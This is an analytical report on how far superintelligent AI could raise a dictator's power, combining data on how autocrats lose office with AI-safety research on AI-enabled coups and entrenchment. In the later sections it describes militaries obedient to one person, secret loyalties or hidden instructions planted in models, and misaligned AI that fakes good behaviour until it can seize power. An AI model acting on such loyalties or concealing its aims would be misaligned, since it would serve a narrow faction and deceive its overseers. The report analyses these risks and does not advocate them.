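# Would a Superintelligent AI Make a Dictator Much More Powerful?

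## What it means for a dictator to have more power

A dictator is a ruler whom no election, court or legislature can lawfully remove against his will. But he cannot rule alone. Soldiers guard him, officials collect his taxes, and informers tell him who is plotting. Any of them may refuse an order or back a rival. Superintelligent AI, which would outperform the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, might take over much of their work. Researchers disagree about how much more powerful that would make him.

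The argument that a superintelligent AI would make a dictator much more powerful starts with the cost of ruling. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and makes them cheaper, but does not originate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and describes a hypothetical dictator with an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots, who no longer needs people to put down an uprising.

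Sceptics reply that intelligence alone does not produce steel, fuel or territory. A ruler with a brilliant plan for a larger army still needs metal, electricity and factories, and his neighbours have armies of their own. Some also doubt that he would be safer at home. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because governments steer people by threatening to punish them, which does not work on autonomous software, and because automation will leave the regime with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

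These positions conflict less than they seem to, since "power" and "superintelligence" each have more than one meaning in the debate.

### Tenure, domestic control and external power

Tenure is how long the ruler stays in office, or his yearly chance of losing it. Domestic control is how far he can make people inside his borders do what he wants. External power is how far he can get his way with other states through force, threats or wealth. Wealth counts because a state can often buy things it couldn't take by force. The forum post *Three Notions of "Power"* calls this bargaining power, the ability to get others to give you things in trade, and distinguishes it from dominance.

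A dictator can be very secure at home and still have little influence abroad. Enver Hoxha ruled Albania from 1944 until he died in 1985, and his secret police left almost no room for organised opposition. But he broke with Yugoslavia, then the Soviet Union, then China. By the end of his rule, Albania was one of the poorest countries in Europe and had no major ally. A dictator can also stay in office for decades with weak control of the country. Mobutu Sese Seko was president of Zaire for more than thirty years, while his government barely functioned in much of it.

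*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) reports that democratic leaders stay in office about half as long as autocrats on average, and that the longer a leader lasts, the worse off his average subject generally is. It also sorts the threats to a ruler by origin: rivals within the existing political order, mass movements that want to replace it, and foreign enemies. A technology could help greatly against one of these and hardly at all against another. For example, cameras that let the police find a protester within an hour are useful against a mass movement, but they help less against a disloyal general and don't help a ruler seize a neighbour's oilfield.

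### How autocrats hold on to office

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition is part of a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a dictatorship, the coalition may consist of some generals, security chiefs and party bosses. When the coalition is that small, the ruler does best by rewarding its members with private goods, such as money and monopolies, that nobody else receives. Public goods like clean water or honest courts would reach the whole population and cost him more for each supporter he keeps.

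Bueno de Mesquita and Smith express the ruler's position as a budget. What he has left to spend as he likes is

R + N·t·f(g) − p·g − W·z

Here R is revenue that does not depend on his subjects' work, such as oil money or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the quantity g of public goods. The ruler pays p for each unit of public goods and a private reward z to each of the W members of his coalition. The more he has left over, the better his chances of survival, so he wants W small. He also wants the selectorate large, because that makes his supporters easy to replace. If the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate has 100,000, a member who deserts to a challenger has only a one in a hundred chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, so a modest reward keeps him loyal.

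In this model, public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but they also make a rebellion more likely to succeed. A government that relies on taxes therefore loses revenue when it suppresses them, while one that relies on oil loses little. In the study's data, governments with a lot of unearned revenue tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods, while those without it tended to provide more of them and to democratise. This applies fairly directly to AI. If machines can replace a ruler's helpers, he needs fewer supporters (a smaller W), and if they can earn his revenue, he depends less on taxing his people, as a ruler with oil does.

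A ruler has to choose the members of his coalition as well as pay them. Able subordinates are the most useful to a dictator but also the best placed to overthrow him, a problem known as the loyalty-competence trade-off. For example, a general who can win a war can probably also organise a coup. Dictators therefore tend to pass over some of the best candidates in favour of safer ones, and they get bad information as a result. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze 2024) observes that weaker advisers are more likely to embellish the truth because they fear what will happen to them if they don't.

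Putkaradze turns this into a mathematical model. The ruler sets a target, random shocks push the country off it, and he corrects in proportion to the gap he sees, which is the true gap minus the deception his advisers have built up. If grain output is 10 points below plan and the advisers have hidden 8 of them, he corrects for 2. The advisers cannot suddenly admit the truth, because output would seem to collapse while they were in charge, so the deception only grows. In the model the ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year, then the country deteriorates over many years while he still believes things are going tolerably well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. That is one series from one country, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the deception never shrinks. When Putkaradze relaxes this assumption, the system becomes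 more stable. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a source of honest information could be as useful to a dictator as another division of police.

Ordinary people mislead him as well. Preference falsification means pretending in public to support a regime that one privately opposes. Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why some major revolutions surprise everybody. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. Suppose that ten people all detest the regime. One will protest whatever happens, another will join once one person is in the street, another once two are, and so on up to nine. All ten end up protesting. But if the person who was waiting for one protester waits for two instead, only the first person protests, although everyone still detests the regime. Neither rulers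 nor revolutionaries can easily tell these two populations apart. Only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution, as Kuran noted in the online magazine Persuasion.

### Two pictures of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, he used it to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. This report uses the word in a sense closer to Bostrom's, to mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy,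 science and engineering.

As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put Anthropic's share at 90% as early as January. This report is about more capable systems, which would also outdo the best generals, spies and ministers.

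All of these definitions describe thinking. They don't specify how many power stations, mines and robots the AI can use, and people make two very different assumptions about that.

Some have in mind a very large skilled workforce that runs in data centres. The best-known version is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei says such a country would run into physical and practical limits, and he explains why with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, more pilots will not help much, and the same is true of adding intelligence when something else is in short supply. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a real example. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours,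 that the project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and she expects AI workforces to make undertakings of that size possible without large human teams. But a great many of those people were building and running the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, which a data centre full of AI physicists would also have needed.

Others picture a system that already has more physical capacity than a great power, with its own factories, energy supply and weapons. The resource objection is strong against the workforce in data centres, but it does not apply to this larger system, which is assumed to have the resources from the start.

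An exchange on an internet forum shows how easily the two get mixed up. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* claims that whoever controls ASI can defeat any opposition. In its example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats the army. The essay does not say what the ASI fights with, but refers readers to a book on how a hostile AI could defeat humanity. A commenter replied that the essay might mean either of two kinds of AI. One is a "god-like" AI with more physical capability than the entire present-day United States. The commenter thought this would take 5 to 15 years to arrive even on aggressive assumptions, long enough for democracies to adapt. The other is the country of geniuses, perhaps with some military drones,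 which would still rely on its host country for energy and staff and so could not simply disregard it.

The commenter's distinction is a good one, but it helps less with dictators than with the imaginary DARPA official, who has to take the power grid away from somebody. A sitting dictator already controls the grid, the police and the prisons, so a data centre that depends on its host country also depends on him. He may need only a modest amount of hardware to watch his population and check his ministers' figures, but he needs an enormous amount to defeat a great power. The resource objection is therefore much stronger for external power than for tenure or domestic control. A workforce in data centres might do a lot for a ruler at home while leaving him about as weak abroad as Hoxha was.

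The data-centre workforce could also gain great physical power, and how fast that happens is perhaps the main point in dispute. Amodei expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of those limits over time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects the change to be quick. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, superintelligent systems that cannot act directly on the physical world invest heavily in robotics, convert car factories to make robots, and have a robot economy running within months. Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that the country of geniuses, a metaphor he had used in 2024 to explain why intelligence has limits, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he suggested that it might build an army of robots.

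### Who has the superintelligence

The answer also depends on who else has such a system. Most writers who are alarmed imagine that only the dictator has one. In Hadshar's account of how this might happen, the first project to automate AI research gets better AI, which does better research, so its competitors fall further behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example of how a lead can widen even if everyone follows the same growth path. If the size of an economy at time t is e^(t^n), with n greater than 1, its growth rate keeps rising. If n is 2 and the leader is one period ahead, the leader's economy is about 20 times the follower's when the follower reaches period 1, and about 150 times when the follower reaches period 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The lead widens this way only if growth keeps accelerating, which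 shortages of energy and materials might prevent.

If everyone has superintelligence, how much power a dictator gains depends on who "everyone" includes. If every government has it but ordinary people do not, rival states can match the dictator's weapons and plans. He gains little power abroad but may still tighten his hold on his own subjects. If his subjects also have it, they can use it to organise and to see through propaganda, and he may gain little power at home or abroad. Hadshar thinks strong commercial competition could spread capable models this widely. One commenter on the essay about liberal democracy doubted that the world is clearly heading for a single dominant system.

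Finally, the dictator's AI may lag behind the best systems, or he may rent it from abroad. A lagging system could be good enough to use against citizens who have nothing comparable, yet useless against a state with a better one. Hadshar points out that AI companies already use some models that they do not release to the public, and that access to the best systems could become very limited, so a dictator who rents might not get them. She also warns of secret loyalties, meaning AI that appears to work for its user while it serves whoever built it. A dictator who dismissed his colonels and ran his security service on a foreign company's model would have to trust that company and the government that regulates it, even though he no longer had to fear the colonels.

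## The historical record of how dictators lose power

Since the Second World War, regime insiders such as colonels, ministers and party colleagues have removed far more dictators than crowds or foreign armies have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and identified the cause for 303. Of those 303, insiders removed 205 (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32 (11%). Another 30 (10%) stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 (7%), and foreign intervention brought down 16 (5%).

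Svolik calls any removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964 counts as a coup, as does Kwame Nkrumah's overthrow by officers in Ghana in 1966. The data exclude interim leaders, rulers who left by a constitutional route such as an election or hereditary succession, and rulers who died naturally, such as Stalin, who had been in power for 26 years. The 68% is therefore a share of forced exits only.

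A regime can survive the fall of its ruler. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines regimes by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. It identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It counts a regime as ended when an outsider wins a competitive election and takes office, when a government with different rules takes power by force, or when the ruling group changes the rules about who can lead. Egypt's regime continued after Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. The Shah's fall in 1979 ended a regime, although Iran stayed autocratic. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

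*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents a third dataset, which covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016. It spans a much longer period than the other two and counts smaller changes as a change of regime. For example, it splits the Shah's monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, while Geddes and her co-authors count one regime from 1925 to 1979. Its coders could also record several causes for one breakdown, because a mass revolt that ends in a military coup does not fit neatly into either category.

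The ways dictators lose power have changed since the Cold War. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reports that military coups accounted for almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid revolt tripled over that time, from 4% to 12%. Military regimes, which change leaders by coup almost routinely, became much rarer, and Western governments began to suspend aid after coups.

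*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) provides the most recent update, which runs to 2019. It covers rulers since the Cold War, other than monarchs, who had lasted at least 20 years. The most common way they lost power was death in office, at 31%, followed by revolt at 24%. Coups accounted for only 10%. These shares are not directly comparable with Svolik's because they include natural deaths and the definition of a coup excludes cases with mass protest. But they suggest that the rulers most like the dictator in the AI debate, who is entrenched and in sole command, have already dealt with most of the danger from their military officers.

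### Which exits AI could close

AI might reduce the risk of a coup by watching military officers or doing their jobs. Svolik's theory suggests that rulers who have not yet secured their power would gain most from this. He distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from established ones, who have taken so much power that nobody in the inner circle can. Few contested autocrats become established, because their allies have reason to stop them. A new ruler who controlled such AI might become established quickly. A ruler like Saddam Hussein, who became established without AI, would gain less.

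William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because an insider could plant hidden instructions in them or a hacker could seize control of them.

Whether a mass uprising succeeds often depends on soldiers too. In December 1989 the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was a prisoner, and he and his wife were dead soon afterwards. His fall depended on the army's refusal, which could not have happened if his forces had been machines that always obeyed.

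Comparative evidence supports the same conclusion. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reviewed how long-serving rulers left office and found that those who died in office had elites who agreed on using repression. Islam Karimov's forces responded to the Andijan protests of 2005 with violence, and he ruled Uzbekistan until his death in 2016. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who fell to protests in 2014, had already lost senior loyalists to a new opposition party and faced a mutiny in the army. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers sometimes inferred that the elite agreed from the lack of any visible dissent, which would tend to make a surviving ruler's elite look united.

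Using AI at home does little to protect a dictator from losing power through defeat in war. Whether an AI lead would win the war is a separate question. Foreign intervention accounts for only 5% of Svolik's cases, but his count covers a period of unusually little war between the great powers. It starts in 1946, just after the Allies had destroyed the governments of Hitler and Mussolini. In Djuve and colleagues' longer series, breakdowns caused by interstate war peak around the Napoleonic Wars and again in the mid-20th century.

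Death is even harder to prevent. Personalist rulers hold power themselves instead of sharing it with a party or junta. Since the Cold War, half of those who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years died in office. Unless AI produces medicine that greatly extends life, death can still end a dictator's own rule.

A dictator's regime usually survives his death, however. In *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority), Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place one year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit. The people around a dead ruler had mostly chosen to support him, and they could lose their privileges if they fight over the succession, so they tend to agree on a replacement quickly. Some of the gap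 must also come from selection, since a ruler who stays in power until he dies probably had a stable regime to begin with.

AI could make a regime less likely to survive its leader's death. In highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, 22% of regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. A ruler who replaced his party officials and generals with AI would personalise his regime further. He would leave fewer people with the standing to choose an heir, and fewer with a stake in the choice.

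A dictator could name an heir in advance, but most avoid this because an heir is also a rival. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, amid mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his most powerful associates. With an automated state, a handover would be even riskier, because whoever received the command codes would gain control of the whole state at once.

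Economic collapse is not a separate category in these datasets because it brings rulers down through the other kinds of exit. A ruler in a slump has less money for his supporters and more angry subjects. A slump is also public, so it can set off the kind of sudden revolt that Kuran described. Djuve and colleagues found that low income and slow or negative growth both predict regime breakdown, and that low income is strongly related to breakdown through popular uprisings in particular. Better policing might weaken the link between hardship and revolt, but the ruler would still have less money for his supporters.

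### How much longer would he last?

Suppose a ruler has a constant 6% chance each year of being forced out. His expected tenure is then 1/0.06, or about 17 years. He is fairly secure by historical standards. In one of the datasets that Geddes and colleagues use, autocrats lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, which corresponds to a yearly risk of around 14%. The table divides the 6% in Svolik's proportions and shows what happens if AI prevents nine in ten of the coups and uprisings that would otherwise have succeeded, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

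| Cause of removal | Share of forced exits | Yearly risk before AI | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 68% | 4.06% | 0.41% |
| Popular uprising | 11% | 0.63% | 0.06% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 10% | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Assassination | 7% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| Total | 100% | 6.00% | 1.78% |

His expected tenure rises to 1/0.0178, or about 56 years. Nearly all of the gain comes from preventing coups. Preventing nine in ten coups and no uprisings would give him about 43 years. Preventing nine in ten uprisings and no coups would give him about 18, barely more than before. On these proportions, a system that keeps generals loyal would help him far more than one that finds protesters.

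But 56 years is longer than most rulers have left to live. If a ruler is certain to die 30 years after taking office, his expected tenure rises only from 14 to 23 years. His chance of lasting the full 30 years rises from 16% to 58%.

The result also depends on which data set the proportions come from. Svolik's period includes the decades when coups were most common. Among the long-serving rulers Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, coups account for about 14% of exits and revolts for about 35%, excluding natural deaths. With those proportions, cutting both by nine-tenths would extend the 17 years to only about 30. This comparison is rough, because the remaining exits include some resignations and elections that were not forced removals.

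The most important assumption is that the causes are independent, so that preventing a coup leaves every other risk unchanged. This is unlikely, because an officer who cannot organise a coup might shoot the ruler instead. If half of the risk that AI removes came back in some other form, expected tenure would be about 26 years instead of 56. The estimate could also be too low. Rulers give in to public pressure partly because they doubt that their troops will fire. If obedient machines cut the risk of losing power this way by nine-tenths as well, expected tenure would be about 80 years. A lost war or a financial crisis can raise several of the risks at once, and so could a fault in the AI if it ran the bodyguard, the police and the army.

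Assuming a constant yearly risk is another simplification. The danger from insiders falls the longer a ruler has been in office, so an average over all dictators overstates how much coup prevention would help a long-serving dictator and probably understates how much it would help a new one.

### Could a regime outlive its founder unchanged?

Some writers worry about regimes that last for centuries. The economist Bryan Caplan considered the possibility in an essay, and in the highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

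Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, traces this to two weaknesses. The first is succession. A founder may be a fanatic, but his successors have risen through a bureaucracy and want other things, including safety from the next purge. The second is the example of freer countries. As long as richer and less brutal societies exist, subjects and officials can compare their own country with them, and some officials eventually lose faith in their system. A regime can prevent the comparison by closing its borders, but then it falls behind its rivals in technology and arms.

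A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan therefore distrusts proposals for world government as a cure for other global dangers. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits this is a guess, and nothing in the historical record could establish such a number precisely.

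Later data lend some support to his point about succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, and that it eases most after long personalist rule, even though democracy follows a ruler of 20 years or more in only 24% of cases. Part of this easing may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. Still, the founder's regime usually survives him and becomes somewhat less repressive.

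MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could break this pattern. People's loyalties change and their successors have their own ideas, but software can be copied exactly, so a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because the text can be copied unchanged. An 80,000 Hours article on "stable totalitarianism" describes a dying dictator who hands an AI his army, surveillance system and cyberweapons, with error-correcting code to keep the AI's goals constant. This would deal with the first weakness Caplan identifies, and with the second as well if the AI also defeated every rival state.

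The comparison with scripture can also be used against the argument, because the text of the Bible has stayed fairly stable while Christians have drawn very different conclusions from it and fought wars over them. An AI with fixed goals would have to apply them to situations that the regime's founder never imagined, and two copies facing different situations might disagree about what he would have wanted. The model's values could drift if the regime let it learn, but without learning it would become increasingly out of date, which is dangerous for any regime that still has competitors.

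A dictator would also need to get the right values into the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that nobody has a widely accepted method for aligning advanced AI, that is, for making it reliably pursue what its makers intend. They add that a misaligned system might fake good behaviour until it could take power. If a dictator gave such a system permanent control, it might preserve something other than his own regime. He could keep the power to correct it, but some person or group would inherit that power when he died, and the succession problem would return.

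80,000 Hours objects, more practically, that the plan has many steps. Somebody has to want eternal rule, gain control of a great power or the world, defeat rivals and resistance, and then solve the technical problems. Meanwhile, new technology might help the resistance share information. The article puts the chance of success at 5% even if permanent entrenchment is possible and somebody attempts it, and the overall risk over roughly the next century at below 1%. It warns that both figures are very uncertain.

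These objections are strong against the claim that a regime could last for millennia, but much weaker against the claim that it could last two or three generations longer than it otherwise would. For the shorter period, the AI would only have to stop the founder's heirs from softening his rule, which would not require perfect or permanent values. A system that reported every departure from his instructions to a committee of believers might partly achieve this.

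### Where today's strongmen are weak

The historian Stephen Kotkin (2026), in *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, lists five foundations of authoritarian rule: the means of coercion, a flow of cash, stories about the nation, control over people's life chances, and an international order that the regime can live with. He thinks each one both strengthens the ruler and leaves him exposed.

A dictator guards against his own security services by giving them overlapping duties and encouraging them to hate one another. In Russia, the president's bodyguards answer to neither of the KGB's main successors. Kotkin recommends that democracies exploit these feuds, for example by publicising officials' resentment of the ruler's cronies. If AI did the work of several agencies, there would be fewer feuds to exploit, but the ruler would also lose his traditional safeguard that no single service can act without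 the others.

AI might add less to a regime's control over life chances, because old methods already work well there. When the state is the main employer and landlord, and decides whose children get into a good school, people serve it even if they detest it. Kotkin considers this control in some ways more powerful than the police, and points out that it needs no advanced technology. The regime's stories are more fragile. Chinese schools teach a century of humiliation by foreigners, but the Communist Party has killed far more Chinese people than foreign interventions did, and it has to suppress public discussion of that comparison. AI could obviously help with the censorship, but the stories still have to seem true to people who can compare them with their own lives.

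Kotkin writes that an authoritarian regime's survival is never more uncertain than when power changes hands. This can be true even though 87% of regimes were still in place a year after a ruler's natural death. A 13% chance of collapse within a year is high for a regime that has been stable for decades, and successions that begin with a coup or a revolt go much worse.

A domestic security system gives a ruler little control over the flow of cash or the international order. Kotkin argues that autocrats can survive without raising living standards, and with little or no economic growth, as long as money keeps coming in to pay the police. He says the best money comes from selling oil, gas or minerals abroad. Russia's oil and gas exports have covered as much as a quarter of the cost of its war against Ukraine. The oil has to be shipped abroad and reach a refinery before it earns anything, and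 Kotkin proposes sanctions on the refineries in China, India and Turkey that process it. A ruler with robot police would have a smaller payroll but would still need foreign buyers for his oil.

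## Political theory: replacing a ruler's helpers with machines

Many of the dictators overthrown in coups and uprisings fell because people they relied on stopped obeying them. The argument that AI would make a dictator much more powerful starts from this dependence. A ruler needs people to fight for him, administer the country and pay taxes, and all of them can refuse. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, officials can deliberately lose files, and workers can strike or emigrate. So he has to pay them, listen to them or at least avoid enraging them. AI that did the same work could not refuse in the same way, since it would have no relatives among the protesters and no pension to protect. The ruler could then manage with fewer supporters and treat everyone else worse at little risk to himself.

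Plenty of historical evidence shows that rulers need helpers and that helpers sometimes refuse. The step about AI is less secure because it is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet. The conclusion only concerns what the ruler could do. He might still look after people he didn't need, out of conviction or vanity, but they would have little means of making him do so.

A ruler would need different machines to replace each group he depends on. Software in a data centre could do much of what a tax inspector or a ministry official does. Replacing infantry takes robots and drones, and replacing taxpayers takes an economy in which machines do most of the productive work. A ruler might therefore automate his ministries many years before his army.

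### Three versions of the argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They ask how one person or a small group could seize a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They estimate that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

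Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part, but with machines he would only need to be the person they obey. In one of the report's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys combat robots as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, so they learn to follow both him and the law, and nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, they will carry out his illegal orders in some situations. A sitting dictator would not need this ambiguity, because no court could stop him from naming himself the final authority.

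He would not have to automate the whole army either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. This last step matters most for someone who is already a dictator, because those allies are his winning coalition.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This was true of some autocracies too, and the paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, where such investment helped bring about democracy after two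 generations. Security forces also restrain a government, because it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, and because soldiers can refuse particular orders. Competition with other states pushes governments to automate all of this work, which removes the restraints even if nobody intended to.

Dario Amodei makes a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warns that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he names four technologies that an autocracy could use against its citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers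 on strategy. The Decoder reports that his main worry about the weapons and the advisers is that too few people would control them. Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

The biggest disagreement is about who ends up in charge. In Forethought's main scenarios, one person does, because he made the machines loyal to himself. Amodei also worries about governments and other groups that use AI to take power from everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that any human keeps control. They describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until the important decisions no longer depend on the politicians. The same could happen to a dictator, who would have less control over the state even as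 it gained more control over the population.

These accounts also disagree about how good the AI has to be. The coups Forethought describes require systems far more capable than today's, and most of its military scenarios also require an army that has already deployed them. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only AI that becomes competitive with human workers in one job after another. Two of Amodei's four technologies, surveillance and propaganda, leave the ruler's human helpers in place and make it easier for them to manage the population.

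Partial automation is a problem for all three versions. Suppose machines do 90% of an army's work and human mechanics do the rest. If the machines can't run without the mechanics, a strike by a few thousand people would disable the whole army, so the mechanics can demand a great deal. Automation would have left the ruler with a smaller coalition in which each member is more dangerous to him.

### What a smaller coalition is worth

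The theory of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors can be used to estimate how much a ruler gains when he needs fewer people. Suppose a dictator has a fixed revenue of $1 billion a year, a selectorate of 100,000 people and a winning coalition of 10,000. A rival trying to win over the coalition can promise it the whole billion in his first year, or $100,000 per member. But after that he can choose his supporters afresh from the selectorate, so a deserter has only a one in ten chance of a lasting place in his coalition.

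Suppose that members value a dollar next year as much as 90 cents today. A salary of about $11,000 a year then keeps them loyal. To a member, that salary is worth about $110,000 in total if he stays. If he deserts, he gets $100,000 at once and a one in ten chance of the same salary from the following year, which adds about $10,000. The two options are equal, so the ruler needs to pay only slightly more. His coalition costs him $110 million a year and he keeps $890 million. In symbols, the salary is

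z = (1 − d)·R / (W·(1 − d·W/S))

where R is now his whole revenue, W the coalition, S the selectorate and d the value today of a dollar next year, here 0.9.

Suppose that AI replaces 9,900 of these people, leaving the ruler with a coalition of 100. If he could still pay them $11,000 each, his costs would fall to about $1 million. Whether he can depends on how many supporters a rival would need. If the machines obey whoever holds the palace, a rival also needs only 100 people and can offer each of them $10 million. The ruler then has to pay them about $1 million each, or $100 million altogether, which is only slightly less than before. If the machines obey only him, a rival still has to assemble 10,000 people to fight them and can offer each at most $100,000, so the ruler can keep paying $11,000.

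| Ruler's coalition | Supporters a rival needs | Rival's best offer to each | Salary that keeps a member loyal | Total cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $11,000 | $110 million | $890 million |
| 100 | 100 | $10 million | $1 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $11,000 | $1 million | $999 million |

In this example, cutting the payroll barely helps the ruler unless the machines are loyal to him personally. Otherwise, he has replaced 10,000 modestly paid supporters with 100 very rich ones, any of whom might be able to finance a conspiracy.

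Among other things, the calculation leaves out the fear of prison, which also keeps real supporters loyal and lowers the salary they can demand. It also leaves out the cost of the machines, and robots in particular could use up much of what the ruler saves. But these details don't much affect the comparison between the last two rows, because a supporter's salary depends on what the other side can offer him, and a technology that makes ruling easier for everybody also makes rebellion easier.

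The people outside the coalition lose in either case. Suppose a clean-water programme costs $10 million and is worth $2,000 to each inhabitant. To a coalition of 10,000 it is worth $20 million, so the ruler pleases his supporters more by building it than by sharing out the $10 million in cash. To a coalition of 100 it is worth only $200,000, so he cancels it and hands out some of the money instead. Cash becomes the better choice for him when the coalition falls below 5,000 members. His choice changes because far fewer of the people who drink the water can threaten him, though he is no crueller than before.

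### Would AI labour work like oil?

A ruler with a tiny coalition might still build the waterworks if healthy subjects paid more tax. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds and moves on, but one who settles down and taxes the same villages every year does better if he keeps other bandits out and leaves the villagers enough to plant next year's crop. One of Olson's examples was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who suppressed banditry in the area he controlled. Many people there apparently preferred him to the roving gangs.

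Suppose a ruler takes a third of everything his country produces. He gains from any public spending that raises output by more than $3 for each dollar spent. If a dollar of schooling eventually adds $4 to output, he gets back $1.33 and keeps the schools open. But if AI does most of the work those pupils would have done, the same dollar might add only 40 cents. He would then get back 13 cents, so he would close the schools. He would still build power stations and ports, because machines need them.

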